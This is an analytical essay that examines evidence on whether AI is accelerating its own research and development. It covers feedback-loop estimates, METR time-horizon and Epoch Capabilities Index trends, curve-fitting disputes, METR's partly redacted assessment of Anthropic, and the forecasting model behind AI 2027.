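The test of r above 1 also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. That would be roughly right once AI did all the research and experiments weren't the limit. For now, AI helps human researchers, and a better model may help them only slightly more than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other quantities:

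G = r × f × m

Here f is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and m is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the strength of the loop, G, is above 1, progress accelerates even when human labour and compute stay fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data imply that m is about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. G then exceeds 1 if f is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive, AI's help would just offset diminishing returns.

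To estimate how much AI has helped research, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and between the two releases Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over the 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which makes G about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is probably much too high, because it is self-reported and covers only the human part of research.

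If labour counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. The table shows G for different increases in total effort over the 16 points.

| Increase in total research effort | G if r = 0.8 | G if r = 1 | G if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.6× | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 4× | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.2 |

The loop exceeds 1 only under the most favourable combination of assumptions, in which the staff's figure is taken at face value and efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple.

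Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, which in these terms means a G of 0.1 to 0.2. If he is right, AI has made research as a whole about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This seems plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and such reports often exaggerate.

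Another of Cunningham and colleagues' methods supports Naam's range. They estimate f by multiplying the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers by a coefficient of 0.15 to 0.3, which measures how much the value of that spending rises as models improve. If the share were a tenth, one more ECI point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. The increase needed when r is 1 is 15 per cent, 5 to 10 times as much, and reaching it would take a share of at least half. But the coefficient comes from a 2023 study of older models, and the share isn't public.

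That share is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the proportion of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher using almost no agent time in February 2026, about 150 dollars' worth a day in June and about 600 by late August. At the August rate, that would be 150,000 dollars' worth per researcher over 250 working days.

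The recent loop may therefore be stronger than the two-year average. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that f has probably been rising. They also leave out the extra compute that AI revenue pays for. Including it would lower the threshold, though that feedback is slower. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine team members call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

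A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If growing inputs from outside would by themselves produce a certain rate of progress in efficiency, feedback of constant strength G eventually multiplies that rate by

1 / (1 − G)

With G at 0.2, progress becomes 25 per cent faster, and with G at 0.5 it becomes twice as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a G well below 1. Progress becomes more sensitive to G as G approaches 1, so that a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the rate of progress.

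### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the research loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Whether AI progress is getting more expensive depends on the unit used to measure it. If a developer's models gain 15 ECI points every year while training costs rise 3.5-fold, the cost per point gained also rises 3.5-fold a year. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five points double METR's time horizon. By that rule, the horizon grows eightfold a year, so the training cost per hour of horizon falls by more than half.

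According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls even faster, by about 47 per cent every quarter, or 13-fold a year. This doesn't contradict Garicano and Imas, who are concerned with the cost of the next improvement.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress also doesn't have to slow when each ECI point takes more research effort than the last, if the amount of work done per month rises quickly enough. If the next point takes 15 per cent more effort, a model that raises research output by 20 per cent more than offsets the increase, while a 5 per cent rise would not. Garicano and Imas's evidence shows that the required effort is rising, but to rule out acceleration it would also have to show that AI's contribution is rising more slowly than that effort.

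In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they doubt several assumptions behind forecasts that the economy will grow by more than 10 per cent a year, including the assumption that automated research will lead to explosive technological growth.

### How much research AI does now

These calculations would be easier to check if the laboratories published how much AI contributes to their research. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a partial measure.

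OpenAI recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without human help and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. According to Naam, the models completed 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time were ones that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the period. On METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview completed 80 per cent of tasks that take people three hours.

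Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. The chance of failure also grows with the length of a project. If an AI system has an 86 per cent chance of completing each short task and can't correct its mistakes, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing ten in a row.

But success without help is a demanding measure. A researcher who spends two minutes correcting an agent may save several hours, yet the task counts as one that needed a human. Researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would keep the success rate flat. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but much weaker evidence of how much it speeds up the people who use it.

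Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude did. The share rises above 90 per cent if it includes work on which Claude collaborates, according to Naam, but Anthropic recorded no research that Claude completed entirely by itself.

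Other figures from Anthropic show the same trend. Its *When AI builds itself*, as Cunningham and colleagues report it, found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about the next step in a research project, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This result may matter more than the amount of code, because critics often say judgement will be the hardest part of research for AI.

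### Why delegated work may not speed up progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objects that handing more tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. The delegated tasks may be the easy ones. Some may be tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, such as an extra chart or a test of an unlikely idea. If other steps take most of the time, finishing the delegated tasks sooner saves little time overall.

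Take a research project that lasts ten weeks, with four weeks of writing code, four of waiting for training runs and two of deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks. If coding becomes instant, it still takes six. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction w of the work by a factor of v, the whole becomes faster by

1 / (1 − w + w/v)

If the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads had also taken 26 per cent of the time, doing it instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code could likewise come with a much smaller increase in useful discoveries.

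Economic growth theory has a stronger version of this argument. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automating invention leads to ever faster growth only if machines take over all of it. If people still have to do some of the work, and that work is important enough, growth remains steady. On this view, automating 90 per cent of research could have a very different effect from automating all of it.

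The slowest step can also be in the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two parts. If each part uses half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and it cannot become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the other part. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow again. They expect AI to help most with code whose speed a computer can measure quickly, and less with new model designs, which take longer to test.

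METR found this pattern in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so another model or a better set-up might do much better.

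Running more agents may not solve this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that parallel agents get through many problems faster but help much less when a single problem is too hard for one of them. He acknowledges that he has few experiments to go on. His finding also matters less if Patel is right that AI improves mostly through thousands of small ideas, since agents can share the work of finding those.

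The ten-week project also overstates the limit because it assumes a fixed way of working, whereas people reorganise their work when one step becomes much faster. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers can prepare several projects at once and work on others while each training run finishes. They can also use AI to analyse old experiments more thoroughly before running new ones. If Mythos Preview's better choices about what to try next hold up in practice, researchers will waste fewer training runs, which also eases the compute shortage. Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, yet he still expected a year or more of rapid progress from these tools.

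## Whether measured capability has already sped up or slowed down

If AI is already speeding up its own development, newer models should be improving faster than older ones did. On the two main public measures, progress sped up around 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since. Anthropic's internal data suggest a second acceleration in late 2025, but the company hasn't let outsiders see most of the evidence.

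### Time horizons since 2019

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 METR study, Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They combined three tests because no single one was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one test consists of 66 small steps from software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems that take experts about eight hours. Most tasks in between come from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning and software engineering.

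In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the doubling time depended heavily on the period. The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's report of METR's November 2026 update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
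|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024–2025 | 89 days | 17× |
| Trend in the November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The first three periods all end with the same models, so the 196-day average includes the fast growth since 2024. Before then, the horizon must have taken longer than 196 days to double, on average.

Individual models show how uneven the growth has been:

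| Model | Released | Horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 5.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 6.2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.1 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 months |

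These readings aren't perfectly comparable. The first four come from METR's January table, which predates its March correction of an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Astra's horizon comes from the newest set of tasks. But these differences are small compared with the growth from 3.5 minutes to Astra's roughly 40 hours. Between February 2025 and September 2026 the horizon doubled every 3.4 months on average, compared with every 5.7 months over the previous two years.

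The last column doesn't fall steadily, mostly because the measurements are so noisy. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. Even so, the interval helps rule out the old trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, it would have been about three hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which is below the interval. Doubling every four months would have given 7 hours, and every three months 14, both well inside the interval.

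### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on the index hasn't clearly sped up again since the 2024 increase.

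As a rule of thumb, METR's horizon doubles with every five points, so 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. METR's own series shows nearly the same change. This agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration comes from a quirk in METR's tasks, though both measures consist largely of tasks that a computer can check.

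The scores of individual models look more like a continuing acceleration. The index rose 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 (125.8) to o1 (142.3), 11.5 from o1 to GPT-5 (150), and 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (167). But this pattern is fragile, because if GPT-5's score were only 1.5 points higher, the last two rates would both be about 14 points a year.

### One step up or a continuing acceleration

Reasoning models are a simple explanation for a single step. When developers began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning, they gained a second way to turn compute into capability. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first such model, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's break date. That gap isn't a serious problem, because only a few leading models came out in 2024 and a fitted date can easily be off by several months.

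A one-time increase in the growth rate appears as a kink on a logarithmic plot, with the doubling time falling once and then staying the same. If AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, doubling times should instead keep getting shorter.

GPT-6 Astra allows a rough test of the two. Suppose the horizon had gone on doubling at the average pace between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, once every 3.7 months. Astra would then have had a horizon of about 30 hours. A hyperbolic curve of the form

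h = K / (T − t)^n

has three adjustable numbers, K, T and n, so it can pass exactly through GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Extended to September 2026, it gives about 70 hours. METR's estimate of about 40 hours is closer to the single step. But the two predictions differ by little more than a factor of two, while the interval for Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 13. The test therefore favours the kink only slightly, and a gentler acceleration than this hyperbola would be harder still to detect.

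A speed-up can also be temporary. Ord expects the returns to reinforcement learning to weaken now that it takes up a large share of training compute. If he is right, 2024 to 2026 will turn out to be a fast stretch between two slower ones.

### How tasks and scoring affect the curve

Some of the acceleration could come from the choice of test tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only six tasks that took people between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently solved none of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been limiting cybersecurity training at the time because the skills are dangerous. A developer that later trained on such contests could lengthen its models' measured time horizons a good deal without improving them at much else.

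A few tasks can matter this much because METR's equation converts success rates into horizons. When β is 1, raising the success rate on a group of tasks from 50 to 67 per cent doubles the horizon. In a group of six tasks, that means succeeding on four instead of three. METR reduces this effect by fitting the equation to all its tasks together, but in 2025 the leading models' horizons were in the range where the suite had the fewest tasks.

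How fast capability appears to grow over a few months also depends on the success rate chosen. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, its 50 per cent horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as older models. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of three hours, nearly seven times as long as Opus 4.5's, while its 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours was more than three times as long.

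These problems undermine any claim about the shape of the curve over a few months, but they don't explain the whole speed-up. The ECI uses other tests and changed pace at around the same time, and a handful of contest problems can't account for the growth from one hour to 40 hours.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and evaluates public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

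Cost is one reason. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, keeping the same number of human-timed tasks near the frontier takes ten times as many hours of skilled work as the year before. By spring 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what the existing suite could measure, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

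The new suite includes much longer tasks, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them. Errors in those estimates can look like a change of pace. If METR timed the old tasks correctly but overestimated the length of every new one by a factor of two, the horizon would appear to gain an extra doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the current rate, as models moved on to the new tasks.

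Another difficulty is that models' remaining weaknesses are in work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked them to grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The growth rate can't be inferred from the absence of useful designs, because models may be improving quickly at designing evaluations without yet producing a useful one, or they may not be improving at all.

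Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks mislead about both how well AI does real work and how fast it is improving at it. He writes that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the level of capability but less on how fast it is growing. It reports that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In METR's equation with β at 1, these gains correspond to horizons 2.8 and 3.6 times as long after seven months, or a doubling every four to five months. That is only a little slower than on METR's tests. But a success rate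 of 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks means a horizon of less than about three hours, compared with Astra's 40. This evidence suggests that the horizon on real research is growing at a similar rate but is more than a year behind. A change in the mix of tasks could have raised or lowered the success rates.

### The argument that growth has already peaked

Ge and colleagues read METR's data in the opposite way. Their logistic curve has the form

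h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is a model's horizon and d its release date. The ceiling is γ, δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises, and δ₂ sets when. The inflection point came on 6 June 2025, so on this curve the horizon had been adding less and less per month ever since.

Later models provide a clear test of Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, because its ceiling can be estimated. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, with a horizon of about 3.6 hours in METR's January re-estimate, which is higher than the figure Ge and colleagues used. Their curve misses its data points by only about five minutes on average, so it must have been below roughly 3.6 hours in June 2025. Its ceiling is therefore not much more than seven hours.

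Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes within days of the last model in their data, still under this generous bound. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was above it, though the wide interval left some doubt. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and Astra, at about 40, are clearly above it. The horizon kept growing exponentially long after the curve should have flattened.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which multiplies separate logistic curves for the language model and for reasoning:

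h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model, b, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, r. The data so far have not ruled out this version. After June 2026 the reasoning term can at most double, and so can the base term, which had already passed its inflection. The horizon can therefore never exceed four times its June 2026 level. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass that limit in January 2027.

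Ge and colleagues' evidence for preferring logistic curves within this model is weak. The mean squared error was 204 with two logistic curves and 2,875 with two exponentials. But the exponential version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case (with γ₂ close to zero), which has an error of only 340. The exponential version could have come close to that error, so it must have been fitted to minimize something else. Ge and colleagues fitted both versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then compared them by their errors in horizon length.

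The stated aim of fitting the logistic curve was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, but the curve turned out to be at least as fragile. When a logistic curve is fitted to a series that is still rising, its ceiling depends on the last few points and tends to fall just above them. That this curve failed doesn't rule out a plateau at a much longer horizon.

### A test for faster-than-exponential growth

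Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, tried to define a formal test for the opposite claim. The first derivative of capability with respect to time is the speed of progress, the second is its acceleration, and the third is what Orban calls the "jolt". He looked for periods in which the jolt stays positive.

This is the wrong condition for telling the two kinds of growth apart. The third derivative of an ordinary exponential, e^(kt), is k³ × e^(kt), which is also positive, so steady exponential growth would pass. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times. He also defines a ratio that works better:

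J = (C''' × C) / (C' × C'')

It equals 1 for any exponential, 3 for the simple hyperbola 1/(T − t), and 0 for a quadratic. A value reliably above 1 would be evidence of superexponential growth.

A third derivative is hard to measure. Estimating one from four evenly spaced readings means adding and subtracting them with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1, which makes the error about 4.5 times that of a single reading. Checking whether a logarithmic plot bends takes only three readings, with weights of 1, 2 and 1, and the error is about 2.4 times that of a single reading. With confidence intervals as wide as METR's, even this easier test needs either many more models or a very sharp bend.

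Orban tested his detector only on simulated data, and found no real series on AI capability long and consistent enough to try it on. With little noise, the detector found 95 per cent of the true jolts and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of the other series. With a lot of noise, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent. If one real series in ten were superexponential, a detector with the high-noise error rates would raise about 14 false alarms and 9 correct ones in every hundred series.

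### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public measures leave out models that laboratories haven't released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress there had sped up, how much of the change AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

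METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's illustration that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

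Three unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. These models continue the faster climb after the jump at Claude Mythos, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. Someone looking only at public models could still reach that conclusion, as the blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

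When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate, or because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide to real progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. Taken literally, that means AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. An acceleration that began for other reasons and was then sustained by AI would fit the idea of feedback less well than one that AI drove from the start.

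The strongest claims come from Anthropic's employees, who reported in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because the employees answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously bottleneck the acceleration over the next 12 months. If correct, this bears directly on whether AI researchers can keep making progress when compute is scarce. But METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

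### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. The conclusions do depend on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

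Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and noted that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

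Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much the wording of such reports can matter. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. It adds that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models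 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How far to trust the factor of two

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only statistical uncertainty within one analysis. With other reasonable analytical choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything changed in October 2025.

METR itself raises two further doubts. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks, as the failed evaluation designs also suggest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace were 1.3 times its pace in those years, the acceleration would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5.

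Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work, so it stood to benefit from a report that it was progressing twice as fast. That doesn't discredit the finding, since METR reached its own conclusions. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration either, so it probably didn't bend the data towards one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi.

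Public data fit the lower figure better. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which covers most of the year METR studied, the best ECI score rose 16 points a year, against an average of 14 or 15 since 2024. The METR horizon's doubling time also stayed between three and four months. If progress had doubled in pace across the whole frontier in October 2025, the best score would have risen by nearly 30 points a year. So the acceleration is either mostly limited to Anthropic or too recent to have reached the models that anyone else can test.

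## How the choice of curve changes a forecast

Curves that give nearly the same forecast for next year can give very different forecasts for three years ahead. The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours and applies four assumptions about how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 53 hours | 170 hours | 570 hours |
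| 4 months, lengthening by 10% each time | 110 hours | 490 hours | 1,700 hours |
| 4 months, constant | 130 hours | 1,000 hours | 8,200 hours |
| 4 months, shortening by 10% each time | 170 hours | 6,600 hours | 61 million hours |

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The forecasts for 24 months ahead range from one month of work to more than three years, and the last curve reaches infinity at 40 months. After 12 months, the three curves that begin with a four-month doubling are still within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

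This example shows how much the choice of curve affects the result, and is not a forecast. The starting value of 16 hours comes from METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. It is a lower bound because the model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If the true figure was 32 hours, every number in the table would double. Later data don't help much in choosing between rows. After six months, the three curves with a four-month first doubling give 44, 45 and 47 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about half a year after Mythos Preview, was roughly 40 hours, with margins of error far too wide to distinguish between the three curves.

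If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

months. When d is below 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at that date. With T at 4 and d at 0.9, that is 40 months. Raising d to 0.95 postpones it to 80 months, and with d at exactly 1 it never happens.

Most forecasts ask when AI will pass some threshold. The choice of curve then matters more the higher the threshold is. This table gives the number of months until the horizon reaches each length:

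| Doubling time | One working month | One working year | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 24 | 49 | 95 |
| 4 months, lengthening by 10% each time | 15 | 38 | 106 |
| 4 months, constant | 14 | 28 | 54 |
| 4 months, shortening by 10% each time | 12 | 21 | 30 |

Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to automate coding. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether an 80 per cent horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. AI would reach the 100-year horizon 18 months after the one-month horizon on the accelerating curve, but more than seven years after it on the slowing curve.

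### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how the horizon would change if compute growth slowed. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. The model treats experimental compute as the only limit on research, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030 and assumed that the number of operations per dollar would keep growing at its past rate. On that path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, then more slowly.

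Compared with a simple extension of the seven-month doubling time, the result puts a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 per cent reliability seven years later. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the horizon's growth rate halved at the start of 2028, for example, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2031 would arrive three years late.

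With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The shape of the relation between compute and horizon matters far more. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the returns to compute to fall as models got larger, their curve explained 97 per cent of the variation in the Llama and Qwen data instead of 95. The bend in the curve is too slight to establish from the data, but it lengthened the forecast delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

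The nearest of these dates is already obsolete. GPT-6 Astra's roughly 40 hours is a full working week, and a working month is two more doublings away. Even if each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach a working month by about the end of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins.

The recent pace is also a problem for the model. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons used to grow at nearly the same rate, but its compute grew only fourfold in 2025, while horizons grow about tenfold a year on METR's latest trend. Something other than the amount of compute, probably reinforcement learning, seems to have changed this relationship. A compute slowdown would still delay distant milestones, but by how much depends on whether that change lasts.

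### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast to use a superexponential curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company develops a *superhuman coder* in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

One of the two models behind the scenario extrapolated METR's 80 per cent horizon from 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 45 per cent weight to a superexponential version, in which each doubling was 10 per cent easier than the last, and 10 per cent weight to a subexponential version. It then added a separate speed-up from AI's help with research.

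A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that June. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of it and disputes the rest. One objection follows from the formula T/(1 − d), which doesn't include the starting horizon. If it had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the model's forecast horizon would still have reached infinity on the same date.

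Lifland replies that a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI improves. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the current doubling time, T. With d at 0.9, a one-month error in T moves the date when the curve reaches infinity by ten months.

titotal also pointed out that many different curves fit the past data, and AI Futures Project agrees. The same is true even among curves that speed up. Suppose the number of doublings after t months is

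0.237 × t + 0.00373 × t²

This curve never reaches infinity, but for a year it matches the accelerating curve in the first table almost exactly. After 24 months it gives 3,700 hours instead of 6,600, and after 36 months it gives 170,000 hours instead of 61 million.

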